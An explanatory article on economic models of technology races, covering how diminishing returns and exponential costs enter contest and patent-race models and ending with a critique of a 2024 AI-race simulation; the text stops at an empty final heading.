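# Diminishing Returns and Exponentially Rising Costs in Models of Technology Races

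## What is a technology race model, and where do returns and costs enter it?

A technology race model is a mathematical model or computer simulation in which rivals, such as firms, laboratories or countries, invest to reach or hold the most advanced version of a technology. A leader is at the frontier, the most capable systems that exist at a given date, and a follower is behind it. Economists built early models like this around 1980 to study competition for patents, and researchers have since adapted them to artificial intelligence (AI).

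Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, distinguish a race from ordinary competition by its reward. The first to arrive earns a substantial premium, so a small difference in dates makes a large difference in payoff. They also require that a competitor be able to get ahead, so they do not count several early models as races, because a firm's past research in those models had no effect on its present chance of a discovery. Each firm in those early models decided only once how much to invest, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026); later models let firms watch a rival's progress and respond to it.

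Race models often assume that each extra unit of investment yields less than the last and that the cost of further progress rises exponentially. These two assumptions enter a model at different points but are easy to confuse.

### The parts of a race model

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, wrote down an unusually compact set of parts. Their players decide, all at the same moment, how much computing power to buy at a fixed price per unit. They divide it between performance and safety, and only the performance half matters here. A production function, the rule that turns investment into capability, gives each player a level of performance p:

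p = B · X^β

X is the computing power that a player puts into performance, and B is a constant for the player's productivity. The exponent β is an elasticity, the percentage change in performance when computing power rises by one percent. Returns diminish when β is between zero and one. With β at one half, for example, a player needs four times the computing power to double performance.

A model also needs a contest function, the rule that turns the rivals' efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning the prize. Jensen and colleagues use the simplest one, in which a player's chance is its performance divided by the total performance of all players. A player with performance 2 against a rival with performance 1 has a two-in-three chance of winning. A contest function resembles a production function, but, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions*, its output is a probability,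 and a rival's effort lowers a player's chance.

Contest functions also vary in decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. The most common form raises each player's effort to a power μ, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total. With efforts of 2 and 1, the player with the greater effort wins 67 percent of the time when μ is 1, 80 percent when it is 2 and 97 percent when it is 5. When μ is zero, all players have the same chance, and as μ grows without limit, the chance that the greatest effort wins approaches 100 percent. This form depends on the ratio of efforts, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. Another common form, the logit, depends on the difference, so 200 against 199 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a logit contest to arrival dates, so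 each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by the same factor.

The contest function can itself produce diminishing returns. Under the same simple rule, if a rival's performance is 1, a player that improves from 1 to 2 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, but improving from 2 to 3 raises it only to 75 percent. This happens even if performance rises in proportion to investment. So if extra spending adds less and less to a firm's chance of winning, that alone doesn't show that the technology has diminishing returns.

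Costs can also enter in two places. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the price of computing power is constant, so β alone determines how steeply the cost of higher performance rises. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses separate production and cost functions. In its model, developers of language models compete in several skills, such as mathematics and coding. Each developer has a production function from investment to skill and a cost function that rises with its total investment. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted across the skills, minus the cost. A modeller using this approach can put diminishing returns into the production function and a steep rise into the cost function. If both represent the same difficulty, the modeller counts it twice.

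The last part of a race model is a rule for dropping out. In the basic model of Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms each pay a fixed cost per unit of time for research. A firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, so research loses money at first and becomes profitable only later. One firm alone would profit overall, but two would lose money if both persisted, so one has to drop out. A firm that stops cannot return. The follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead to the end, even though the follower might still get lucky and make the discovery first.

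Other models treat exit differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops advancing keeps earning from the technology it has already built. Jensen and colleagues let nobody enter or fully leave, so their model is a poor guide to whether rising costs reduce the number of competitors. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a simulation that combines diminishing returns with exponential costs, gives a country with heavy losses a one-in-ten chance of quitting each month.

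When a model includes chance, a single run shows only one possible history. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with new random draws and look at how the outcomes vary.

### Returns and costs in numbers

A marginal return is the extra gain from one more unit of investment. Returns are constant when every unit adds the same amount, and diminishing when each unit still adds something, but less than the one before. Returns are negative only when an extra unit lowers the total.

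A cost curve shows how much it costs, at a given date, to reach each level of capability. It is exponential if each equal increase in capability multiplies the cost by the same factor.

The table shows two separate made-up examples. For the three capability columns, the number on the left counts the units invested, and the figure in brackets is the marginal return. For the three cost columns, the number on the left is the capability level to reach.

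| Units invested, or level to reach | Capability, constant returns | Capability, diminishing returns | Capability, returns that turn negative | Linear cost | Quadratic cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (+10) | 10 (+10) | 10 (+10) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 (+10) | 18 (+8) | 16 (+6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 (+10) | 24 (+6) | 18 (+2) | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 (+10) | 28 (+4) | 16 (−2) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
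| 5 | 50 (+10) | 30 (+2) | 10 (−6) | 10 | 25 | 32 |
| 6 | 60 (+10) | 31 (+1) | 0 (−10) | 12 | 36 | 64 |

Under diminishing returns, going from four units to five raises investment by 25 percent and capability by about 7 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.3. A player in that column may still want the sixth unit if the prize is large enough, but a player whose returns have turned negative would not want it for any prize, even if the unit were free.

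The quadratic and exponential cost curves are hard to tell apart at low levels. They are equal at levels 2 and 4, and the quadratic cost is higher at level 3. By level 20, the linear cost is 40, the quadratic 400 and the exponential a little over a million. Anyone with data on only a few steps can fit either curve and reach very different conclusions about later costs.

When the price of a unit of investment is fixed, the cost curve is the inverse of the production function. Exponentially rising costs therefore imply diminishing returns, but returns can diminish without costs rising exponentially. For example, if capability grows with the square root of investment (an elasticity of one half), doubling capability takes four times the investment, so the cost curve is quadratic. An exponential cost curve requires returns to diminish faster, with capability growing as the logarithm of investment,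 so that each doubling of investment adds the same amount of capability. Raman and colleagues use a logarithm in their worked examples.

The phrase "equal step" presupposes a capability index, a scale for scoring a system's ability, and the choice of scale changes the shape of the cost curve. For example, if cost is the square of the capability level, levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cost 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Relabeling those levels as grades 0 to 4 makes each grade cost four times the one below it, so the quadratic curve becomes exponential although the technology has not changed. A claim about exponential cost therefore means little without a stated index.

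### Training compute as the measure of investment

Models of the AI race usually measure investment in terms of compute. Broadly, compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. Training compute is a narrower term for the number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

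*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes two ways outsiders can estimate a model's training compute. The first is to count operations. For the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the group multiplied 25,000 pieces of text per training step by 300,000 steps and by about 310 million operations to process each piece. It then multiplied by three, because adjusting the model after each pass takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself. The result is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The second way is to multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI suggested using 30 percent for that fraction for large language models.

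Developers also pay for researchers and data, but Jensen and colleagues focus on compute, partly for simplicity. They add that computing power contributes more to progress in deep learning than capital does in other American research sectors, and that a laboratory can respond more easily to a change in the price of computing than to a change in researchers' wages. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on regulation, notes that the amount of training compute is easy to calculate, is a single number, and does not go out of date as tests of capability do. A developer also cannot reduce it without losing capability if its methods stay the same.

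However, algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability each year. Counting only the compute used in the final training run also leaves out much of a leader's spending. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A follower who can skip some of those experiments may spend less to build the same system.

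Models also differ in what compute produces. In Jensen and colleagues' model it produces a level of performance, while in Gan's it produces the pace at which capability advances, so at an elasticity of one half, quadrupling research compute doubles that pace. Two models with the same elasticity can therefore describe different technologies.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of AI costs often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

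- Returns to compute diminish. This concerns technology, because it describes how much extra capability a further calculation yields with the methods of the day, whoever pays for it.
- The cost of a given level of capability rises exponentially with that level. This also concerns technology, because a cost curve is a price list that faces every developer at a given date, including prices for levels that nobody has yet bought.
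- Spending has risen exponentially over time. This concerns behaviour, because it records what developers chose to buy and what their customers and investors were willing to fund.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. This growth doesn't show which of the three cost curves in the table applies, because a company whose revenue doubled every year could double its spending every year under any of them. Epoch AI says that rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. If revenue and funding stopped growing, spending would flatten, but the cost curve would stay the same.

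Spending over time doesn't show the shape of a cost curve, because the curve itself shifts as developers advance. Suppose a developer doubles its budget in a year when better methods halve the cost of every level. It reaches a level that would have taken four times the original budget a year earlier. Someone who looked only at the budget would underestimate how steep the original curve was.

### Why the assumptions matter

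Forecasts of how many developers will stay at the frontier depend on assumptions about costs and budgets. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast to 2028, depends on the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest training run. If that run takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5 percent leaves room in theory for twenty. Epoch AI's projections to 2030 likewise vary with the investment in the largest run, the total number of models each year and the number of models near the largest. A race model instead derives these quantities from how much each player is willing to pay for the next step and who can no longer afford it.

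Whether a lead lasts depends on the same assumptions about returns and costs, which have opposite effects. If a leader with five units and a follower with two each invest one more, the diminishing returns in the table give the leader a gain of 1 and the follower a gain of 6, so the gap narrows. The follower's position looks much worse if it has to match the leader's level on an exponential cost curve. A follower at level 3 has spent 8, and level 6 costs 64 in total, so it must spend another 56, compared with 6 on the linear curve. The cost of catching up is this additional spending needed to match a capability the leader has already reached. Better algorithms may lower it over time by letting developers with fewer resources reach the same level.

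## How do diminishing returns and rising costs change spending and the odds of winning?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize. One of its models includes both diminishing returns and rising costs, and is simple enough to solve by hand. Gordon Tullock introduced the model's usual form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending to win privileges such as a monopoly. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the work that followed.

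### Spending when the players are identical

Suppose that n players compete for a prize worth V. Player i chooses an amount of effort x_i, such as a quantity of compute, and wins with probability

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + … + x_n^r)

Contestant i pays c · x_i^k whether it wins or loses. The exponent k sets how fast costs rise, with linear costs when k is 1 and quadratic costs when k is 2. If capability is x^β and the contest function raises capability to the power μ, then the exponent r equals β times μ, the elasticity of capability times the decisiveness of the contest.

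Each player chooses the effort that maximises its expected prize minus its bill, taking the others' efforts as given. At the best choice, one more percent of effort must cost as much as it brings in. It raises the bill by k percent. It also raises the player's odds by r percent, which adds r · p · (1 − p) percentage points to its chance of winning. When the extra cost equals the extra expected prize,

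spending = (r/k) · V · p · (1 − p)

Identical players each win with probability 1/n, so each spends V · r(n − 1)/(k · n²). Corchón gives the same formula for linear costs, where k is 1.

When r and k are both 1, each of two players spends V/4, so together they spend half the value of the prize. If k rises to 2, each spends V/8. Steeper costs reduce spending because players cut their effort by more than enough to offset the higher cost of each level of effort. Lowering r to one half while k stays at 1 also reduces each player's spending to V/8.

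The constant c doesn't appear in the formula. If the price of compute doubles and k is 1, each player buys half as much and spends the same amount.

Adding players lowers what each one spends but raises the total. With r and k at 1, spending per player falls from 0.25V with two players to 0.19V with four and 0.09V with ten, while total spending rises from 0.5V to 0.75V and 0.9V. The total approaches (r/k) · V as the number of players grows, so if r/k is one quarter, the players together never spend more than a quarter of the prize.

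### Why setting both can count the same difficulty twice

Only the ratio r/k matters for spending, and a change of variables shows why. Let e be the money a player spends, so that e = c · x^k. Effort is then (e/c)^(1/k), and x^r becomes (e/c)^(r/k). If all players face the same c, it cancels, and the chance of winning becomes

p_i = e_i^s / (e_1^s + … + e_n^s), where s = r/k

This is a contest in money with linear costs and a single exponent. Corchón uses the same substitution to turn differences between players in the contest function into differences in cost. A model with square-root returns and linear costs is therefore the same contest as one with constant returns and quadratic costs, with the same spending and odds.

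Suppose a modeller has evidence that doubling capability takes four times the money. They can represent this by setting β to 1/2 and keeping costs linear, or by keeping β at 1 and making costs quadratic. Either choice gives s = 1/2 when μ is 1. If they do both, s falls to 1/4, and doubling capability in the model takes sixteen times the money. With two players, each player's predicted spending then drops from V/8 to V/16, although the evidence supports only V/8.

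A modeller can still use both exponents if each has its own evidence. Measurements of how capability responds to compute would set β. Setting k above 1 could then represent a compute price that rises as a developer buys more, for example because chips or electricity are scarce.

Data on spending and market shares alone can't distinguish a difficult technology (low β) from a market in which being better matters little (low decisiveness, μ). With a prize of 100, linear costs and a unit price of 1, two players each spend 12.5 whether β is one half and μ is 1, or β is 1 and μ is one half. But capability reaches only about 3.5 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. This difference is important when capability affects something else in the model, such as the date of arrival or the risk of an accident.

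### What a cost advantage is worth

If two players value the prize equally but have different costs, c1 and c2, they still spend the same amount. Each player's spending depends on p · (1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. This product is the same for both, because one player's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing.

The player with lower costs gets more effort for the same money, and its odds of winning are (c2/c1)^s.

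| s = r/k | Spending by each player if costs are equal | Odds with half the rival's costs | Odds with a tenth of the rival's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V/4 | 2 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
| 0.5 | V/8 | 1.41 : 1 | 3.16 : 1 |
| 0.25 | V/16 | 1.19 : 1 | 1.78 : 1 |

A player that pays half as much as its rival for each unit of effort wins 67 percent of the time at s = 1, but only 54 percent at s = 0.25. Strongly diminishing returns therefore help the weaker player, and a modeller who counts the same difficulty twice makes a race look closer than it is.

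Corchón proves that when costs are linear and the odds depend only on the ratio of efforts, two players spend in proportion to how much they value the prize. A country that values winning twice as much as its rival would then spend twice as much.

These results assume s is at most 1, which guarantees that the formula gives each player's best choice. At s = 2, the formula would turn a twofold cost advantage into odds of 4 to 1. The weaker player would then spend 0.32V for a one-in-five chance of winning V. It would lose money on average, so it would do better to spend nothing.

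Spending also stops being equal when a third player joins. Suppose two players have unit costs of 1 and a third has unit costs of 2. At s = 1, the third player's costs are just high enough that it spends nothing under Corchón's condition for taking part, although it would win a third of the time against either rival alone. At s = 0.5, it does spend something and wins about 24 percent of the time. When s is below 1, the first unit of spending is so productive that every player spends something, unless a fixed cost keeps it out.

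### How a decisive contest can cancel diminishing returns

An exponential cost curve doesn't have the form c · x^k, so it needs separate treatment. Let the cost of capability q be e^(kq), where k now measures how steep the exponential is. Turned around, this gives

capability = (1/k) · ln(spending)

Suppose the contest function is a logit with odds of e^(κ × lead), where κ is the decisiveness of the contest. A player's lead is 1/k times the logarithm of the spending ratio, so

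odds = (spending ratio)^(κ/k)

This is the same contest in money as before, with s = κ/k, so s is proportional to decisiveness (κ) and inversely proportional to the strength of diminishing returns (k). The table shows three degrees of decisiveness for a technology in which each unit of capability costs ten times as much as the one before.

| Odds from a lead of one unit | κ/k | Odds from spending twice as much | Spending by each of two equal players |
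|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.30 | 1.23 : 1 | 0.075V |
| 10 : 1 | 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.25V |
| 100 : 1 | 2 | 4 : 1 | 0.5V |

The technology is equally difficult in each row. In the second row, players spend as though returns did not diminish. In the third row, two equal players together spend as much as the prize is worth. A market would be highly decisive in this sense if nearly every customer bought the best product, however small its advantage. An exponential cost curve therefore implies restrained spending and close odds only if κ is small relative to k.

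Rescaling the capability index doesn't affect this comparison. If each old unit becomes two new ones, κ and k both halve and their ratio stays the same. But a modeller still needs evidence on κ, which is harder to find than evidence on costs. Gan, for instance, sets κ so that the laboratories in the model choose to put half their compute into research.

The logit contest has very different consequences when costs are linear. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared a contest based on the ratio of the resources two sides commit with one based on the difference, which is the logit form. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing always loses to a rival that commits something. It keeps some chance of winning under the difference form, so giving up can be its best choice. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, one player values the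 prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. The first player spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still wins about 7 percent of the time.

If cost instead rises exponentially with capability, with κ equal to k, the same two players spend 64 and 16, and the weaker one wins 20 percent of the time. The stronger player spends almost the same as before, but the weaker one no longer gives up. Hirshleifer pointed out that the result about giving up relied partly on a constant marginal cost, and that rising marginal costs could allow an outcome in which both sides take part. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended the result about giving up to larger contests with linear costs, finding that at most one player is active when chance has a large or moderate influence on the outcome.

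Corchón objects to contests based on differences in spending because the odds then depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or cents. Using the logarithm of spending removes that problem, since changing the currency shifts both players' capability by the same amount. But a player that spends nothing then has a capability of minus infinity and can never win. If players can get some capability for free, perhaps from published research, the first dollar adds only a limited amount, and a player with a small enough prize again spends nothing.

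### Whether more rivals make each firm try harder

Patent-race models add time to the contest, so the timing of payments matters. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), each firm makes a single payment at the start, which sets its rate of discovery from then on. Returns to this payment may increase at first but must eventually diminish. Firm i's chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. If firms don't discount the future, this is the contest solved above.

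Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 and each firm's rate of discovery is the square root of its investment. Going from two firms to four lowers each firm's investment from 1.25 to 0.94 but shortens the average wait for the first discovery by about 42 percent.

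In *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply to Loury's paper, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed only the costs. Their firms pay a fixed amount to enter and then a running cost until one of them makes the discovery. Under this assumption, each firm invests at a higher rate when it has more rivals. A new rival still makes a slow firm more likely to lose, but it also shortens the time a firm has to pay the running cost.

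With the same prize and square-root returns, and leaving out the entry fee, each firm spends at a rate of 11.1 in a race between two firms and 18.4 in a race between four. But the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the four-firm race ends so much earlier that each firm's expected total spending falls from 1.67 to 1.07. A developer that builds its own data centres before a race is closer to Loury's firms, while one that rents compute by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

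The assumption about returns matters more for entry. When returns diminish from the first dollar, Loury's firms make a profit however many of them compete, so new firms keep entering. If returns increase at first, profits fall to zero at a finite number of firms, each below its most productive scale. That last result also depends on when firms pay their costs. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm that covers its entry fee must already be past its most productive scale. In both models, firms invest more than is best for society because each ignores the losses it causes its rivals, and too many firms enter when returns increase at first.

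### When a small lead ends the race

A firm cannot build up a lead in either of these models. In the basic model of Fudenberg and colleagues, experience accumulates, and an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make the rival leave at once. The leader will be the first to reach the point where it would profit even if both firms stayed in the race. From then on it has no reason to quit, so the follower would have to. Because the follower can foresee this, it gains nothing by paying for research in the meantime.

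This result holds only if research succeeds only with experience, the prize is too small to support two firms, and the follower cannot overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues relax the last condition by splitting research into two stages. A follower with less experience may complete the first stage by luck and become the favourite, so staying in the race can be worthwhile.

In their third model, a firm can advance one step per period at a low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost, and it sees its rival's latest move only after a delay. A firm racing alone would always choose the slower pace. This lets a follower catch up by paying for speed while the leader economises. If two steps cost no more than twice as much as one, a leader would have little reason to slow down, and a follower with the same top speed could rarely gain on it.

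Even so, a follower quits if it is two or more steps behind, while two level firms both advance at full speed if the finish is near enough. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 12 and the leader has three steps to go. A follower one step behind then drops out with a probability of 96 percent. Its expected profit is zero, and the leader's is about 83. If the two firms were level at that point, each would expect to earn 26.

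As the delay in seeing a rival's moves shrinks, a follower drops out at smaller gaps, and eventually any lead is decisive. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which players can choose risky moves. A follower that is not far behind stays in because a lucky move may let it catch up. If the risky moves become predictable, the smallest lead again ends the contest.

### Whether leaders invest more than followers

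When the follower stays in the race, the leader usually invests more than the follower. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled firms that make uncertain progress and respond to each other, and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same for a race with two stages. In an earlier model, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

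The contest solved above can reproduce this pattern and show how it depends on returns. Suppose the prize goes to the first firm to complete two steps, each step is a separate contest with s = 1, and one firm has completed a step. If the follower wins the next contest, the firms are level, and each can expect to earn V/4 from then on. The leader therefore has 3V/4 at stake, the difference between winning the prize and being level, while the follower has only V/4 at stake. Since firms spend in proportion to their stakes, the leader spends 0.14V and the follower 0.05V. If the follower catches up, each then spends 0.25V.

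Diminishing returns weaken this effect but don't reverse it. At s = 0.5, the leader spends 0.077V and the follower 0.046V. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 78 percent, slightly above the 75 percent it would have if both firms had equal chances at every step.

Rising costs at the frontier can hurt the leader more. Suppose s is still 1, but each unit of effort costs the leader four times as much as it costs the follower, who is repeating a step the leader has already taken. The stakes are unchanged because the firms would face equal costs once they were level, so the leader still spends three times as much as the follower. But its money buys less progress, and it has only a 43 percent chance of winning the next contest and ending the race, while the follower has a 57 percent chance of closing the gap.

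## What happens in a simulation that assumes both?

Richard Murdoch Montgomery posted *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* as a preprint in September 2024. Its abstract lists diminishing returns and exponentially increasing costs among the model's features. The model simulates five countries month by month for ten years.

One inspiration Montgomery names is the arms-race equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who studied the causes of war. In Richardson's equations, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own stock is already large. The countries in Montgomery's simulation also respond to one another, but through their shares of a world market for AI.

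### The equations and rules

Each country has a development level p and an investment level q, neither of which has a unit. Its return in a given month is

R = p · e^(1 − q) · 10,000, up to a maximum of one billion

and its cost is

C = p · e^q · 10

Profit is R minus C. A country's market share, M, is its return divided by the total return of all countries.

In an ordinary month, three rules apply:

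- Investment changes by a random amount that depends on market share. It rises by 0.1 to 0.3 if the share is below 10 percent, and by 0 to 0.2 if the share is between 10 and 30 percent. Above 30 percent, it moves up or down by at most 0.1.
- Development grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1M + 0.05q.
- A country that loses more than 1,000 in the month has a one-in-ten chance of quitting.

Other rules take over near the end. When a country's return passes 900 million, its q goes to 2 and its p grows by 20 percent a month. While any country is above 900 million, those below 700 million also go to a q of 2, and their p grows by 10 percent a month. A country "dominates" when its return reaches one billion. (The web version of the preprint omits several minus signs, including the one in the return formula, so the PDF is the safer source for the equations.)

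Montgomery also published the full Python code, which few modellers do. Janssen, Pritchard and Lee (2020), in *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models*, checked 7,500 articles about simulations of interacting individuals and found available code for only 11.2 percent of them. Montgomery's code differs from the printed equations. It keeps q between 0 and 2, a limit missing from the equations, and it removes a country from the market once that country reaches one billion.

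### The results of ten runs

Montgomery ran the code ten times, with 120 monthly rounds in each run.

| Country | Starting p | Starting q | Runs in which it reached one billion | Final return, lowest to highest (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0 | 0.6 | 10 | 1,000 in every run |
| China | 1.0 | 0.6 | 9 | 293 to 1,000 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7 | 837 to 1,000 |
| India | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 277 to 638 |
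| Russia | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 182 to 356 |

The program also reported that −16 runs ended without domination, because it subtracted the number of individual successes (26) from the number of runs (10). Montgomery points out the error and gives the correct number, zero.

The preprint concludes that AI development tends toward an oligopoly, in which a few countries dominate and the others struggle to catch up. It gives the United States a slight edge over China, describes Germany as a surprise contender, and lists the risk that countries drop out among its key findings.

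Some of this doesn't follow even from the table. The United States and China start with the same values and follow the same rules, so the difference between ten and nine is due to chance. Germany finishes third, which is where it started. "Domination" is also a misleading name for a fixed level of return that any number of countries can reach. In six of the ten runs, three countries dominated at once.

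### One month worked by hand

The calculations from here on apply the published equations and code but are not Montgomery's own. Unless stated otherwise, they replace each random draw with its average.

The United States starts with p = 1 and q = 0.6. Its return is 10,000 · e^0.4, or 14,918, and its cost is 10 · e^0.6, or 18. The five returns add up to 67,864, so the American share is 22 percent. A share between 10 and 30 percent raises q by 0.1 on average, to 0.7. Development, p, then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.022 + 0.035, to 1.057. With these new values, the return falls to 1.057 · 10,000 · e^0.3, or 14,268.

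| Country | Return | Cost | Market share | New q | New p | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,918 | 18.2 | 22.0% | 0.7 | 1.057 | 14,268 |
| China | 14,918 | 18.2 | 22.0% | 0.7 | 1.057 | 14,268 |
| Germany | 13,190 | 13.2 | 19.4% | 0.6 | 0.840 | 12,525 |
| India | 12,755 | 10.4 | 18.8% | 0.5 | 0.731 | 12,047 |
| Russia | 12,083 | 8.1 | 17.8% | 0.4 | 0.623 | 11,346 |

Every country invested more and became more developed, yet every country's return fell. With average draws, the American return keeps falling for ten months, to about 11,900, and doesn't regain its starting level until month 16.

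### Returns to investment are negative, then increasing

In the formula, the marginal return on investment within a month is negative, although Montgomery writes that returns grow with investment at a diminishing rate. Since q appears only in e^(1 − q), a higher q always lowers the return in that month. If the random draw had left American investment at 0.6, the return after one month would have been 15,694. The largest possible increase, to 0.8, would have reduced it to 12,971.

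Investment pays off only later, by making p grow faster. The table shows both effects, assuming a market share of 20 percent.

| q | Return per unit of p | Cost per unit of p | Return divided by cost | Monthly growth of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,183 | 10 | 2,718 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16,487 | 16 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 27 | 368 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 6,065 | 45 | 135 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 3,679 | 74 | 50 | 12% |

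If the market share stays the same, faster growth takes about 21 months to make up for the immediate loss, however large or small the increase in q.

The growth column has no diminishing returns either. Each extra 0.5 of investment adds the same 2.5 percentage points to growth. Because growth compounds, the gains get larger over time, and the second unit of investment adds more to p than the first. After a year, a country's p is 1.27 times its starting value if q is 0, 2.25 times if q is 1 and 3.90 times if q is 2.

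Growth doesn't slow as a country becomes more advanced, either. A country with a q of 2 needs a p of about 272,000 to reach one billion, and the same growth rule applies there as at a p of 1. The model multiplies every country's p by a factor greater than one each month, so exponential growth is an assumption of the model and applies to the laggards as well as the leaders. Montgomery nonetheless treats the leaders' exponential growth as a sign that a technological singularity, or runaway technological growth, may be near.

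### The exponential cost changes nothing

Dividing the return by the cost gives

R/C = 1,000 · e^(1 − 2q)

Development cancels out, so this ratio depends only on investment. At the American starting value, the return is 819 times the cost. At the code's investment maximum of one billion, it is still 50 times the cost, though a country that jumps past the maximum in its last month can bring the ratio down to about 41. No country can make a loss, so the dropout rule never applies in the code, even though the risk of dropping out is one of the preprint's key findings.

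The only other place the code uses the cost is in the graphs of profit. Market share depends on returns alone, and investment depends on market share, so deleting the cost formula would not change any of the ten sets of final returns.

Costs would have to be about 50 times higher for a country with a q of 2 to lose money. If they were 100 times higher, its monthly loss would be about as large as its return, and it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another 90 months. The cost therefore either has no effect or drives countries out. Unlike in contest theory, it never makes them spend less, because no country considers its own profit when its investment changes.

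The printed equations set no upper limit on q, so a model rebuilt from them alone would produce a different race, in which dropping out was common. Losses begin when q passes 3.95. With average draws, the United States and China would reach that point in about month 34, and each would then have a one-in-ten chance of quitting every month.

The cost is also exponential in investment, but a cost curve relates cost to the level of capability, which in this model is p. For a country with q at 2 and growth of 12 percent a month, total spending to date is about 690 times its current p. Doubling p therefore doubles total spending, so cost is linear in p.

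### How many countries win depends on when the simulation stops

Every country's p keeps growing, so every country would reach one billion if the simulation ran long enough. At 12 percent growth a month, India ends the ten runs between 4 and 11 months short of one billion, and Russia between 9 and 15 months short. Germany misses in three runs, each time by less than two months.

If every random draw equals its average, the United States and China reach one billion in about month 104, Germany in month 118, India in month 124 and Russia in month 129. No country would dominate if the simulation stopped at month 100, but two would at month 110, three at month 120 and all five at month 130. The code would then crash because it would search for the highest return in an empty list.

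The preprint's discussion section presents the results as possible paths over the next five years and describes the world of 2028, but the simulation covers ten. According to comments in the code, Montgomery doubled the length from 60 months to 120, and values in the return formula and the growth rates were also increased. Even with the higher values, the American return at month 60 is only about 3.4 million, or a third of one percent of the level needed to dominate.

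The countries drift apart before the finish because the term 0.1M makes a country with a larger market share grow faster. Diminishing returns and exponential costs do not cause the gap. By about month 100, the United States and China each have 43 percent of the market and grow by 14.3 percent a month, while Russia has less than 3 percent and grows by 10.3 percent. The American return, which was 1.2 times Russia's at the start, is then about 20 times Russia's. Without the market-share term, the gap would stop widening once every country's q had reached 2.

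Another rule in the code has the opposite effect. When the United States and China reach one billion, they leave the market, and Germany's share jumps from about 6 percent to 52 percent. Its monthly growth rises from less than 11 percent to about 15 percent, and it reaches one billion two months before the simulation ends. If the two leaders had stayed, the rule for laggards would have held Germany's growth to 10 percent, and Germany would have finished at about 670 million. Germany's occasional success, which Montgomery presents as evidence that surprise contenders can emerge, depends on the winners leaving.

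### A penalty near the finish

China's result in the fourth run is the strangest of the ten. It finished with 293 million, behind both India and Russia, although it had started well ahead of them.

The rules near the finish may explain this. A country with more than 30 percent of the market no longer tends to raise its investment, so its q can drift down from 2. A low q increases its return, which helps keep its share above 30 percent, but slows the growth of its p. If its return then passes 900 million, the code sets q back to 2. For example, if a country had a return of 920 million and a q of 1.5, its return would fall to 670 million, even though its p grew by 20 percent that month. The return falls after a reset whenever q was below about 1.82 beforehand.

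The rule for laggards can have the same effect earlier. When another country passes 900 million, a country with a return of 450 million and a q of 1.5 drops to 300 million. This could have happened to China when the United States or Germany passed 900 million. A single drop doesn't fully explain China's result, because finishing behind Russia suggests that its p had grown slowly for some time. The preprint gives only the final returns for this run, and the code doesn't fix the random seed, so nobody can reproduce it.

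### What ten runs can and cannot test

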